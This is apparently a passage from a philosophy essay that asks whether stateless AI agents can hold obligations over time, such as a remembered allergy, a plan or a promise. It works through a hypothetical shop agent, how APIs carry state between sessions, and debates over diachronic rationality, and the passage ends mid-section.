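# Can Stateless AI Agents Have Obligations over Time, and Who Must Remember Them?

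## What is a stateless agent, and what is a diachronic obligation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a catalogue, writing to a customer or placing an order. Some of what an agent writes in one conversation looks like a commitment about a later one. Philosophers have long argued about what ties a person's conduct to what they learned, decided or promised earlier. This question is awkward to apply to AI agents because many of them keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software stores it.

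Suppose a shop runs an AI agent on its website. On Monday a customer, Dana, tells it that she is allergic to latex. In working notes that Dana does not see, the agent plans to check on Thursday whether her delivery has arrived. When she hesitates over a raincoat, the agent promises to hold the price until Friday. On Thursday she opens the chat again, and a new session starts with no record of any of this. (A session is one continuous exchange whose text the software can show to the model.) She asks for gardening gloves, and the agent recommends a latex-coated pair. She asks about the raincoat, and the agent quotes Thursday's higher price. Nobody has checked on the delivery.

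We use "learns", "plans" and "promises" here as we would if a shop assistant had written the agent's text. This leaves open whether an AI system can really promise anything, which needs a separate argument.

### Why Thursday's session starts empty

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Talking to Dana does not change them. A company might later train a new model on stored conversations, though OpenAI, for example, does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer consents. Even where training on conversations is allowed, a shop could not rely on it to add one customer's allergy to the model by Thursday.

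The shop's software sends the model some text x, and the model returns an output y drawn from a probability distribution p(y | x, θ), where θ is the model's weights. On Thursday, the weights are either the same as on Monday or those of a newer model that has also had no contact with Dana. What happened on Monday can therefore affect Thursday's answer only if some trace of it appears in x. The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps no record from one call to the next unless someone supplies the record again as input. OpenAI describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". The Chinese developer DeepSeek says in *Multi-round Conversation* that the server behind its chat interface does not record the context, so the caller must send the whole history every time.

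The same holds inside Monday's session. Suppose Dana asks for washing-up gloves ten minutes after she mentions the allergy, and the agent suggests vinyl because the software resent her earlier messages with the new one. The text available to the model in a single call is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. In the company's current models, the window holds up to a million tokens (pieces of words), far more than a chat about raincoats will fill, although accuracy and recall decline as it fills.

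The caller also decides what this past contains. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer can write earlier turns and send them under the model's name. A shop could delete the price promise from Monday's transcript before resending it, or add a promise that the model never produced.

Then the session ends. Anthropic also sells Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other businesses. Its *Using agent memory* warns those businesses that, by default, each session starts without the state the agent built up in earlier ones. But the transcript stays on the server until the business deletes it, so on Thursday the shop may well still have access to Monday's words. A person usually forgets because the trace has faded or they cannot find it, whereas Dana's agent "forgets" because nothing put the record into its input.

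### How software carries Monday forward

A model's scaffold is the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools and stored records. The simplest way for a scaffold to provide continuity is to resend the conversation. Some developers now store conversations on their own servers so that businesses don't have to resend them. Google's *Interactions API*, for example, stores requests unless the caller switches storage off. Servers vary a good deal in what they keep.

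| Interface | What the server keeps | What would bring Monday into Thursday's call |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Messages API | No conversation, by default | The shop resends the conversation |
| Anthropic, message threads (beta) | The conversation, until five minutes after the last request | The shop resends the conversation, since the thread has expired |
| DeepSeek, chat interface | No conversation | The shop resends the conversation |
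| OpenAI, Responses API | Each response, for 30 days by default | The shop passes the identifier of Monday's last response |
| OpenAI, Conversations API | The conversation, with no 30-day limit | The shop passes the conversation's identifier |
| Google, Interactions API | Each request, by default | The shop passes the identifier of Monday's interaction |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | The transcript, until the business deletes it | The shop attaches a memory store to the new session |

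In every row the shop has to do something, even when the interface "keeps state". Such an interface stores a record under an identifier, but the shop must still recognise Thursday's visitor as Dana and send the right identifier. The model itself remains stateless. OpenAI charges for the stored earlier turns as input on each new request, as one would expect if the server were feeding them to the model again.

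Long conversations become slow and expensive to resend, so scaffolds also summarise them. In this process, which developers call compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). One version runs in the business's own software. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives that version's default instructions in full. They tell the model to write the summary for itself or for another instance of itself, and to preserve "Any promises made to the user", among other things. So at least one developer already expects a promise to last after the text in which the model made it has been replaced.

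The terms are less certain to survive. Anthropic says this method is less suited to tasks that need precise recall of early details, and a price with an expiry date is such a detail. The business can also have a cheaper model write the summary, or replace the summary instructions with its own and leave promises out. In OpenAI's version, the compacted record is opaque and not meant for people to read, so a shop could not check whether "until Friday" was still there.

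A scaffold can instead use a persistent store, which is a file or database outside the model that lasts after a session ends. Bhat (2026), in *Build agents that remember your users*, sets up an example much like Dana's shop. A customer tells a shopping agent that they wear a medium, want no animal leather, usually spend under $200 and like earth tones, and the agent writes this to a file. In a second session, with the same persistent store attached, the customer asks only for a work bag. The agent reads the file and suggests vegan leather and canvas bags in earth tones, within the budget.

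Dana's allergy would carry over in the same way, but the price promise might not. Bhat's instructions for the store cover sizes, style, budget and materials to avoid, and tell the agent to add anything new it learns about the customer's preferences. They do not mention promises the agent has made, so a shop that copied this design could keep a good file on Dana without recording what it had promised her.

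In both arrangements that Anthropic describes, the business controls the store and can refuse or erase any record the model tries to keep. In Managed Agents, the business must attach the store when it creates the session and cannot add one later. It can make the store read-only, and it can edit or delete any entry. In the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the business provides the storage itself. The model only requests file operations, and the business's application carries them out. The interface automatically instructs the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context may vanish at any moment.

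A memory store does nothing until a session starts. If Dana stays away on Thursday, no call takes place, and even a perfect note about her delivery goes unread. Starting a session without her requires a scheduler. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces one that opens a new session each time the schedule fires. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the business writes the opening message in advance and can choose whether to attach a memory store. Without a store, Thursday's session has only that message to go on. If the shop pauses the schedule on Wednesday and resumes it on Friday, the Thursday check never happens, because the service does not make up missed runs.

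Anthropic also limits each organisation to 1,000 schedules, unless the organisation arranges otherwise. A busy shop would therefore probably run a single daily session that works through a list of open plans, rather than create a schedule for every customer, and someone would have to design that list. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that retain state, treats such ledgers of open commitments as a distinct type of persistent state, along with the triggers that prompt an agent to act. As the survey classifies these works, researchers have focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it.

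### Stateless model, stateless session, stateless product

People say that AI agents have no memory, and also that they now have it. Both claims can be right, because "stateless" applies at three levels.

A stateless model is one whose output depends only on its weights and its input. This describes the models behind all the interfaces above, including those that come with memory features. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, are speaking of this level when they point out that a language model will not recall earlier commitments unless the user reinserts the context. (They go on to argue that agents built on such models lack a stable identity, which bears on who could hold an obligation.)

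A session is stateless if it begins with nothing from earlier sessions. Software can carry information between sessions without changing the model. For example, sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begin with a fresh context window, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that instruction files that users write and notes that the model writes carry knowledge from one session to the next.

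A stateless product, such as Dana's shop, has no way to carry information from one session to another. Many products in 2026 are not stateless. In the Claude app, for example, memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. On Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until the individual user turns it on.

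Statelessness remains mostly in the agents businesses build for themselves. Each call to the Messages API or DeepSeek's chat interface starts blank unless the developer writes code to carry over earlier context. An agent built with the Strands Agents software framework starts every conversation from zero until the developer adds a memory manager. Privacy rules can also limit memory. Anthropic does not offer Managed Agents, including their memory stores, for work covered by HIPAA, the American law on health information. A pharmacy in the shop's position would have to store the information about Dana's allergy itself or not keep it.

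Even a product with memory can behave like one without it. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an agent that orders a spring roll in peanut sauce for a user with a peanut allergy, who ends up in hospital. The user may have told the agent months before to forget the allergy, or the agent may have had the record but not retrieved it for this task. Knowing that a product has memory therefore does not settle much about obligation. We also need to know whether a particular record reached a particular call and, if it did not, why.

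### Requirements at one time and across time

A synchronic requirement applies to an agent's attitudes or acts at a single time, and has the form "if A at time t, then B at t." An agent violates a synchronic requirement of consistency if it tells Dana in one message that the price holds until Friday and that it expires on Wednesday. A diachronic obligation links what an agent does at one time to what it did, learned or undertook earlier. It has the form "if A at t₁, then B at some later t₂, unless something lifts the requirement in between." "Obligation" here covers requirements of rationality as well as what one party owes another.

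In Thursday's session, the agent recommends latex gloves, and nothing in its input mentions latex. Taken alone, the session contains no inconsistency. The fault appears only when someone compares it with Monday's session, which is why statelessness causes trouble for diachronic norms in particular.

If the scaffold adds a line to Thursday's input stating that Dana is allergic to latex, and the agent still recommends latex gloves, its advice conflicts with information in the same call. A synchronic standard is then enough to fault the agent, because the failure occurs within a single call. The only diachronic step left is carrying the line from Monday to Thursday, and it is far from obvious that this was ever the agent's responsibility.

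Dana's case contains three kinds of diachronic requirement. Keeping what one has learned starts from evidence. Nobody undertook anything when Dana mentioned her allergy; she gave the agent a reason to believe something, and by Thursday nothing had weakened that reason. If she had written on Wednesday that a doctor had ruled the allergy out, the agent should have changed its view. (A seller's duty not to injure its customers is a different requirement, though the same lapse can breach it.)

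Keeping a plan starts from the agent's own decision. The agent may drop the Thursday check for a good reason, such as the courier confirming delivery on Wednesday. If the agent doesn't check, Dana can't complain that it dropped the plan, because she never heard of it. Any fault lies in the agent's failure to do what it had decided to do. If the agent had written to her that it would check on Thursday, the plan would have become something close to a promise.

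A promise is owed to the person it was made to, the promisee. Here the promisee is Dana, and she can release the agent by saying she no longer wants the raincoat. The agent cannot release itself just because the price has gone up. The promise also expires, so a record that gave the price but left out the date could lead the agent to offer Monday's price in December.

A scaffold has to meet each of these requirements differently. The allergy has to be in the input whenever Dana shops. For the plan, something has to start a session on Thursday whether or not she turns up. For the promise, the shop needs a dated record, and the agent needs a way to affect the price at the till, which memory alone cannot provide.

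### Four parties, two questions

Four parties were involved in what happened to Dana. The developer trained the model. The operator, here the shop, deployed it in a service. A tool provider supplies a component such as a memory store or a scheduler. Dana is the user. One company can fill more than one role. In Bhat's example Anthropic is both developer and tool provider, while a shop that connects the memory tool to its own database provides its own memory store.

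Any of them might have changed what happened on Thursday. The developer could have trained the model not to offer price holds it cannot honour. The shop could have attached a data store, and a tool provider could have lost the entry or skipped the run. Dana could have mentioned the allergy again, although she may reasonably have thought that once was enough. None of this yet shows who had a duty to remember, meaning a duty to ensure that an undertaking is on record and available when it falls due.

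For each of the three requirements, we can ask whether it binds at all when Thursday's agent has no access to what happened on Monday, and if so, whom it binds. Even if forgetting excuses the agent completely, or the agent was never the sort of thing that could owe anything, Dana may still have a claim against the shop to Monday's price. And even if the promise binds in full, it may bind only the shop, much as a business can remain committed to what an assistant told a customer after the assistant has left. The unannounced plan is different because nobody but the agent ever had it. If the requirement to follow it through does not fall on the agent, there may be no one else for it to fall on.

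## Is it irrational to forget what one has learned?

Dana's agent recommended latex gloves on Thursday, although nothing since Monday had weakened its reason to believe she was allergic. If a friend did this, Dana might be annoyed, but she would probably say he had forgotten, not that he was irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be right. Some think rationality requires people to retain what they have learned, while others think it depends only on how their beliefs fit together, and fit their evidence, at each moment. Both groups write about people, so any verdict on Dana's agent has to be inferred from their views.

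### A rule for changing one's mind

The strictest version of the demanding view comes from Bayesian epistemology, which describes beliefs by degrees of confidence, called credences. They run from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). At any one time, rational credences must obey the laws of probability. Over time, they must change by a rule called Conditionalization, which Carr (2014) sets out in *Don't Stop Believing* roughly as follows:

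Cr₂(H) = Cr₁(H | E) = Cr₁(H ∧ E) / Cr₁(E)

If E is the strongest proposition a person learns between time 1 and time 2, then her time 2 credence in any proposition H should equal her time 1 credence in H on the supposition that E is true.

Let A be the proposition that Dana is allergic to latex. Say that the agent starts Monday with a credence of 0.05 in A, because one customer in twenty has the allergy. (The figure is invented, and "credence" here is shorthand for how strongly the agent's advice leans one way.) Then Dana speaks. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the agent takes her completely at her word, so that what it learns is A itself. Its new credence is

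Cr₁(A | A) = Cr₁(A) / Cr₁(A) = 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.

On Thursday Dana asks for gardening gloves (G). An agent that is certain of A gives "A and G" the same credence as G alone, so its credence in A given G is still 1. The same is true of anything else it might learn, provided it had not already ruled that out. Under Conditionalization, then, an agent never loses certainty, so it should be as sure of the allergy on Thursday as it was on Monday, but the new session starts with a credence of 0.05 in A.

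Before Dana speaks, the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the allergy and 0.95 to its absence. Afterwards it assigns 1 and 0, and in the new session it returns to 0.05 and 0.95. Each of these states is acceptable on its own, since the probabilities add up to 1 and fit the text in the model's input at the time. The agent breaks a rule only when it goes from 1 back to 0.05 without any evidence against the allergy.

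Carr also formulates a more general norm, diachronic evidentialism, under which an agent should change her beliefs only by updating on new evidence. If Dana's agent had allowed for the chance that Dana was mistaken and raised its confidence only to 0.97 on Monday, the drop to 0.05 would still violate this norm, even though the agent was never certain.

### The case for judging one moment at a time

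In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden (2015) argues that there are no rules of this kind. He calls a person at a single moment a time-slice and defends two claims. According to Synchronicity, your attitudes at other times have no direct bearing on what you ought to believe now, though they can matter indirectly, for example by leaving you with a memory. According to Impartiality, you should treat your beliefs about what you thought at other times the same way as your beliefs about what other people think.

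One reason for accepting Synchronicity is internalism, the idea that being rational means thinking sensibly given your own perspective on the world. A brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a machine, may be just as rational as you are, because it responds sensibly to the experiences it has. Hedden takes your perspective to consist of your present mental state, so a past that has left no trace in that state is as external to you as the laboratory is to the brain. Carr reports that other philosophers argue that you may be unable to know what you used to believe, so it cannot affect whether you are rational today.

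Hedden borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel there by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, they will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way, you are certain of your route. Once you arrive, you have a vivid memory of mountains, but you would also have one if you had come by the sea, so your credence that you came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. Yet you have learned nothing new about your route, so Conditionalization would keep your credence at 1. Carr thinks that cases like this count against Conditionalization but not against diachronic evidentialism.

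More ordinary forgetting also causes trouble for Conditionalization. You are certain now of what you had for breakfast. Years from now you will have no memory of it, and Hedden thinks it would be crazy for you to still be certain. The same seems right for Dana's agent. If Thursday's session had no note about Monday and still treated her allergy as certain, it would be following Conditionalization, but anyone who read its input would think it had invented a medical fact about a customer.

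Hedden's other argument concerns personal identity. A teletransporter scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers argue about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But Hedden says we only need to know what evidence each duplicate has to work out what she should believe. A rule that ties your beliefs to your own earlier beliefs would require us to settle the identity question first. People can't yet be duplicated this way, but Dana's shop could easily do something similar by resending Monday's transcript in two separate calls. Hedden's view has the real advantage that we could assess both replies without deciding which of them, if either, came from "the same agent" as Monday's.

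Impartiality also matters in practice here because the shop can write turns in the model's name, so a line in the input presented as the agent's own recollection may not be one. On Hedden's view, the agent should weigh such a line as it would the same words from a colleague, according to how reliable the source is.

What would replace Conditionalization? Sarah Moss, whom Carr quotes, thinks it naive to read the rule as literally linking credences at two times, and recommends a synchronic reading. Hedden's version assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of belief, a thesis called Uniqueness. There is then a single correct starting point P, the prior, which gives the plausibility of every proposition before any evidence comes in. If Eₜ is all the evidence you have at time t, your credences at t should be

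Crₜ(H) = P(H | Eₜ).

As long as evidence only accumulates, someone who follows this formula will change her mind exactly as Conditionalization requires. If she loses evidence, the two come apart. Monday's evidence includes the allergy, so the agent's credence should be 1. Thursday's does not, so it should be 0.05, and the new session has it exactly right. A stateless model even resembles Hedden's picture in form, since fixed weights play a part somewhat like P and the input a part somewhat like Eₜ. (That is no guarantee that the weights encode anything close to the *rational* prior.)

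Many philosophers reject Uniqueness, and without it Hedden needs another way to criticise a physicist who constantly switches his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics. He suggests that it may be irrational, at a time, to have a policy of abandoning one's current credences, even if it is not irrational to lose them. Someone who took a pill every evening to erase the day's learning would then be at fault in the evening, and no diachronic norm would be needed to explain why. An agent designed to start afresh comes close to this case, though the policy belongs to the scaffold and the model may have no information about it. Philosophers disagree about whether norms of this sort can replace diachronic ones. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts fail and sketches a new one.

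There is also an old argument that breaking Conditionalization costs money. On Monday, when the agent is certain of the allergy, it would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Dana is allergic. On Thursday it values the ticket at 5 cents and would sell it for 6. If it makes both trades, it loses 93 cents whether or not she is allergic. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and David Lewis showed how to construct one against people who violate the rule.

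Hedden rejects the charge of irrationality. Two people can each act rationally and still predictably both end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and he sees no reason to treat two time-slices of one person differently. DiGiovanni, who also defends this approach, describes the selves at two times as different decision-makers who may need to coordinate. Hedden's reply seems fair, but the shop still bears any loss, because both sessions bet with its money.

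### Losing evidence and throwing it away

Carr's main objection is that, if losing evidence is never irrational, then discarding it isn't either. Suppose a man with strong views on whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that goes against him. He ought to become less confident. Instead, he involuntarily loses every trace of the study and stays as confident as before. At each moment his beliefs fit the evidence he still has, so he is not irrational under a theory with only synchronic norms. Pointing out that he didn't do it on purpose doesn't answer the objection, because people don't choose their cognitive biases either, and biased beliefs can be irrational.

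Someone on Hedden's side could answer that the man already had a bad disposition, because he tended to lose unwelcome studies. Forgetfulness is a poor excuse when only the inconvenient facts go missing. The end of a session, by contrast, erases information indiscriminately, including Dana's allergy, her shoe size and her compliments about the website. The man's case is closer to that of a shop that told the model, when summarising long conversations, to keep what customers like and leave out what they complain about. Carr herself allows that forgetting might differ psychologically from discarding, and that only discarding might be irrational.

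Carr also imagines a woman whose beliefs change completely every minute, at random. When asked where she is from, she says Orlando, a minute later Paris, and then Guelph. She meets every synchronic norm at every instant, however demanding those norms are. Carr thinks she is clearly doing worse than someone with stable beliefs. Hedden considers a similar case, in which a demon keeps changing a woman's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes. He thinks her beliefs should change each time, and calls this bizarre and unfortunate, but not irrational.

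I doubt that trading intuitions about demons will settle this, because the underlying disagreement is about what someone's evidence is. For Hedden, it lies in her present mental state. Carr says that if diachronic evidentialism is right, it includes all the evidence she has ever received, whether or not she can still access it. Dana's words on Monday are therefore part of Thursday's evidence on Carr's account but not on Hedden's, and the verdict on the gloves follows from whichever account we accept. The idea that beliefs should follow the evidence doesn't favour either side, though people often associate it with Hedden's. The blog post *Evidentialism and time-slice epistemology* even says that those who hold this idea should accept diachronic norms on evidence itself, though it leaves the argument for another time.

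Carr's 2014 draft has a more radical argument, which the outline of the published paper no longer includes. On a popular theory of mind, your beliefs are whatever credences make the best sense of how you are disposed to behave. Whatever makes it true that you believe something at a given moment then also makes it true that you don't believe the opposite, so nobody is ever incoherent at a single time and in a single context. People seem incoherent because they act on one belief in one context and on a contrary belief in another, as when someone says one thing and later does another. All incoherence would then be diachronic, and a philosopher who rejected diachronic norms would have no coherence norms left.

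This argument is only as strong as the theory of mind behind it, and Hedden could reject that theory. But it bears on how we describe an AI agent. A language model produces its text piece by piece, so if a single message gives Dana two different expiry dates for the price, someone who accepted Carr's argument could say that the conflict is between an earlier stretch of behaviour and a later one, even though it looks like a plain synchronic inconsistency.

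### When forgetting pays

Some forgetting seems to be an improvement. David Christensen, another critic of diachronic norms, imagines a "credence downloader" that replaces your credences on a topic with those of someone better informed. You would lose the few things you know that she doesn't, but gain much more. If it is rational to end up in that state, rationality cannot require you to retain everything you have learned.

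In Carr's example, a coin is either fair or biased, and you think the two equally likely. If it is biased, it has a three-in-four chance of landing heads. You learn that it landed heads, and your colleague learns whether it is biased. You may swap your credences for hers, but you can't have both pieces of information. Carr measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between each credence and the truth (0 for a false proposition, 1 for a true one). Given what you know, the expected inaccuracy is 0.48 if you keep your credences and 0.275 if you swap, so swapping looks worthwhile even though you would forget how the coin landed. Had it landed tails, keeping your credences would have been better, because tails is fairly strong evidence that the coin is fair.

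Carr suggests that a defender of Conditionalization can either insist that the swap is useful but not epistemically rational, or adopt a more liberal norm, on which an ideally rational agent's credences change only to maximise their expected accuracy. Carr suspects that such swaps occur only in science fiction, except perhaps for clearing out mental clutter.

Clutter is an everyday engineering problem for AI agents. Recall declines as a context window fills, so dropping some old text may well improve a model's answers. Cutting an hour of chat about raincoats to make room for a product's safety sheet could be a good trade by Carr's liberal norm. The agent's forgetting between Monday and Thursday is harder to defend this way. A fresh session costs the shop less to run, but the agent lost the information about Dana's allergy without learning anything about her or about gloves in return.

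### Norms for reasoning

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) grants Hedden more than Carr does. He accepts for the sake of argument that what you ought to believe at a moment depends only on your mental state at that moment, but he argues that it doesn't follow that all norms of rationality are synchronic. Reasoning, like motion, happens over an interval. Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because there is no instant at which it moves ignores this. Similarly, nobody can violate a policeman's order "Don't move!" at an instant, but it is easy to violate over a second or two.

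*There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Hlobil, 2015) gives an example of what a purely synchronic view leaves out, adapted here to gloves. An agent believes that a certain pair has no latex warning on its label, that latex gloves always have the warning, and that other gloves never do. It concludes that the pair is latex-free. It might reason validly that latex gloves would have had a warning. Or it might reason fallaciously that latex-free gloves have no warning and this pair has no warning, so the pair must be latex-free. The agent's beliefs before and after are identical in both cases, so the difference in rationality must lie in the step between them.

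Hlobil replies that the fault lies neither in an intermediate state, because someone who stopped there would not yet have committed the fallacy, nor in a standing disposition to reason badly, because someone can have the disposition without acting on it. A defender of Hedden may say that norms of reasoning exist but derive from synchronic ones, because good reasoning is just a way of arriving at the right beliefs. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's (2017) review of Hedden's book, illustrates what is odd about this view with Professor Lucky, who forms her beliefs at random and, by an absurd fluke, always believes exactly what her evidence supports. Hardly anyone would call her rational, even though she always arrives at the right beliefs.

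These arguments establish that some diachronic norms exist, which is their only aim, but they don't obviously help Dana. Podgorski's norms apply to processes, meaning continuous causal patterns of mental states, and no such process runs from Monday's session to Thursday's. The model did no reasoning about her allergy between those sessions, so it did not reason badly. Within a session, however, an agent that compares six pairs of gloves and loses track of the allergy at the fourth has reasoned badly. *Continuing on* (2015) argues that unprompted changes of belief are a problem because they undermine reasoning that takes time. On that account, the worst time for a session to end is in the middle of a task.

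### Why forgetfulness looks irrational anyway

If Hedden is right, we need to explain the strong impression that people should be consistent over time. Doody (2019) does so in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. Suppose you pay a nickel to swap your banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. You look foolish, though each trade may have matched what you wanted at the time. Doody suggests that because people depend on cooperation and unpredictable people make bad partners, we have come to want, for its own sake, a flattering and plausible story about ourselves. Someone who trades back and forth passes up an easy chance to protect that story. Her mistake is synchronic, since she acts against something she cares about *now*.

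Doody is explaining sequences of choices, so this does not directly answer Carr's examples about belief. He does consider creatures with no social instincts, and thinks we should not fully trust our sense that they too would be irrational. A similar doubt may apply to an AI agent. Nobody has shown that Dana's agent wants a good story about itself, and if it doesn't, Doody's explanation gives no reason to call its behaviour irrational. Whether or not it is irrational, Dana would have reason to mind, because an adviser whose view of her allergy changes from one visit to the next is hard to rely on.

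### Falling short without being at fault

It is tempting to cut all this short by saying that Thursday's session *could not* have remembered, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Whether that principle holds for moral duties is a separate matter. For belief, Carr thinks it is simply false. A man in a tinfoil hat may be unable to stop believing contradictions, and this doesn't make his beliefs rational. Nobody believes all the logical consequences of what they believe, or has infinitely precise credences, yet many epistemologists treat both as ideals. Forgetting is if anything an easier case, since the person has already been in the required state and only had to stay in it. She can't make herself remember, but people can't generally make themselves believe things either. (Carr invites her readers to try believing that she is a goat.)

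Carr thinks epistemic rationality has nothing to do with blame, so she does not fault people for forgetting. This makes her dispute with Timothy Williamson, who writes that "Forgetting is not irrational; it is just unfortunate", much less sharp. Carr answers that it is *epistemically* unfortunate, which she regards as a gentler way of saying that it falls short of an ideal. Formal epistemologists often call any such shortfall irrational, while others reserve the word for people who are at least a little insane. Dana's agent may well be irrational in the first sense but clearly isn't in the second. Hlobil similarly allows that the norms of reasoning could be the same for everyone, even if we excuse thinkers who are too limited to follow them.

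But perhaps Thursday's agent is merely ignorant, like someone who has never heard of Dana's allergy, and nobody would call that person irrational. Carr tentatively answers that norms of rationality describe an ideal gatherer of information, who does not know everything but keeps what she finds. She credits Wolfgang Schwarz with an analogy that fits this case well. Suppose we are building a robot to collect information in whatever surroundings it ends up in, and we can program it to change its beliefs only in response to new evidence. It seems obvious that we should, because otherwise it will lose information. This is a good argument about design, but it is less clear that it shows anything about the rationality of a robot whose builders decided otherwise. They may have had decent reasons, such as a customer's request that the shop keep no record of her health.

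Carr compares the norms of rationality to traffic laws to explain what a thinker who can't live up to the ideal should do. Drivers should avoid getting speeding tickets, but if they get one they should pay it, and if they don't pay they should turn up in court. A driver who already has a ticket can no longer be perfectly law-abiding, but the law still applies to her and now requires her to pay. Similarly, a thinker should be coherent both at a time and over time, and one who can't manage both should at least be coherent at a time. Carr calls this relative rationality, because what it requires depends on a thinker's limitations.

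The fallback is more demanding for Dana's agent than it sounds. If the agent can tell from its instructions that sessions start empty and that many customers are regulars, it has evidence on Thursday that someone may already have told it something important. It still has no reason to raise its credence in a latex allergy much above 0.05. But a one-in-twenty chance of harming a customer is enough to justify a short question before it recommends latex gloves. Hedden could agree, since the reason for asking depends only on what is in the agent's input that day.

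The comparison also depends on whose limitations count. Thursday's session alone cannot recover what Dana said on Monday, so only the fallback applies to it. If the agent is the model, scaffold and stored files together, then it could have stored what she said, and by Carr's standard it falls short by not having done so.

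## Do plans bind an agent that will not remember them?

The plan to check on Dana's delivery was the agent's alone. If anything went wrong when nobody checked on Thursday, the mistake was in the agent's practical reasoning, its reasoning about what to do. Philosophers of action ask how much weight a past decision should have in such reasoning, and how much it still has once the person forgets making it. Game theorists ask how an agent should act if it knows in advance that it will forget.

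### What a past decision adds

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that intentions should be stable. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (Ferrero, 2012) discusses Bratman's proposed norm. According to this norm, you are irrational if you intend on Monday to do something on Thursday, remain confident throughout that your grounds adequately support that intention, and drop it on Thursday anyway.

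Under a simpler norm that left out the grounds, if you intended on Monday to act on Thursday, you ought still to intend it on Thursday. Suppose the agent misreads an order on Monday and plans to cancel it on Thursday. Under this norm it ought to go ahead, even if by Thursday it sees no reason to cancel. Merely having intended something would then make it rational to do, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

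The obvious repair, applying the norm only while the agent still sees good reason to act, makes the plan redundant. If Thursday's agent can see a decisive case for checking on the parcel, it should check, whether or not it ever planned to. So anyone who thinks that past decisions matter has to explain how a decision can make a difference without justifying itself.

Plans do make an indirect difference, because people act on them. If Monday's session had asked the courier to hold a replacement parcel until Thursday, the waiting parcel would be a new reason to check on Thursday. Ferrero calls this a snowball effect, while Bratman seeks a more direct one. For a stateless agent, though, the indirect effect may last longer, because the courier still has the parcel after the session ends.

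### Ferrero's two constraints

Ferrero defends two constraints of his own, R1 and R2. R1 applies to activities that take time and need the agent's continuing support, such as following a delivery from the warehouse to the customer's door. If you intend to carry out such an activity, you ought to believe that, as long as you are still able to, you will keep seeing its point and approving of it until it is finished. You can also comply by giving up the intention. Someone who sets out to write a novel while convinced that she will think it worthless by spring is already violating R1, regardless of what happens in spring.

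R1 therefore applies to Monday's session, which had everything it needed to comply. If its instructions said that each session starts empty, and it had no way to leave a note, it had little reason to believe that a later session would attend to Dana's parcel. R1 has a loophole, because it covers future approval only on the assumption that the agent keeps the ability and opportunity to act, and one could say that losing the record takes away the ability. But the agent would still be relying on a plan that it had no reason to expect anyone to carry out.

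On Ferrero's account, someone who can't count on her own future cooperation may intend something more modest, such as preparing for a possible later action or setting up a device that will get her to do it. For Dana's agent, that would mean writing an entry in a memory store or scheduling a session. Ferrero is wary of devices that force a reluctant future self to cooperate, but he doesn't object to reminders, which people welcome when they arrive.

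R2 is about keeping an intention you already have. Deliberation takes time and effort, so people rely on memory to preserve the conclusion without the argument behind it. Ferrero calls an intention preserved this way a summary. Suppose you seem to remember an earlier intention, and you believe that your memory of it is accurate, that the intention is still warranted, and that your resources for deliberation are limited. R2 then requires you to keep the intention unless you adopt an alternative you consider equally well supported.

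You can usually judge whether an intention is still warranted without deliberating again. If you have no more information or time to think than you had on Monday, you have no reason to expect a better answer now. The earlier intention matters only through your belief that the case for it still holds, so R2 avoids bootstrapping.

Suppose the scaffold had put a line from Monday into Thursday's input, telling the agent to check Dana's delivery. If Thursday's session has no better information about the parcel than Monday's did, it should follow the line, even if the line gives no reasons. If the courier has confirmed delivery in the meantime, it may reconsider. The condition about correct preservation is harder for the agent to meet than for people. People can ordinarily trust their memory of what they intended, but the shop might have written or altered the agent's line. It is also debatable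 whether such a line is a preserved intention or only a report that an earlier session had one.

Without that line, R2 has nothing to apply to. If a person forgets an intention before the time comes to act, Ferrero says, R2 does not require her to adopt it again. It governs what she does with an intention she remembers now. He thinks the same holds for other familiar requirements. Someone who intends to go to Paris ought to intend to book a train if she believes she needs one, but she isn't incoherent if she fails to book because she has forgotten about Paris. She may still be irrational if she can see decisive reasons for going and does not form an intention to go.

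On this account, Thursday's session violated nothing by failing to check. Ferrero allows that a failure of memory might be some other kind of rational failure, and that an agent who systematically lost its intentions would lack the background that rational planning needs. But he doubts that rationality requires anyone to preserve each particular intention. *Diachronic Structural Rationality* (Ferrero 2014) argues that the most important structural pressure over time counts only against arbitrary interference with the mechanisms that retain attitudes. By that standard, we could object if the shop deleted entries at random from its agent's memory store. It is harder to object to ending a session that never had a store, because there was no mechanism to interfere with.

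### Agents that can work it out again

Forgetting a plan would not matter much to an agent that could always reconstruct it. Ferrero starts from idealised agents of this kind, which he calls "frictionless deliberators", using Bratman's term. They deliberate instantly, with full information, and their values don't change. Their only limits are practical, so they still need to do some things in stages. But they don't need to settle anything in advance or remember what they settled, because at any moment they can work out afresh what to do next.

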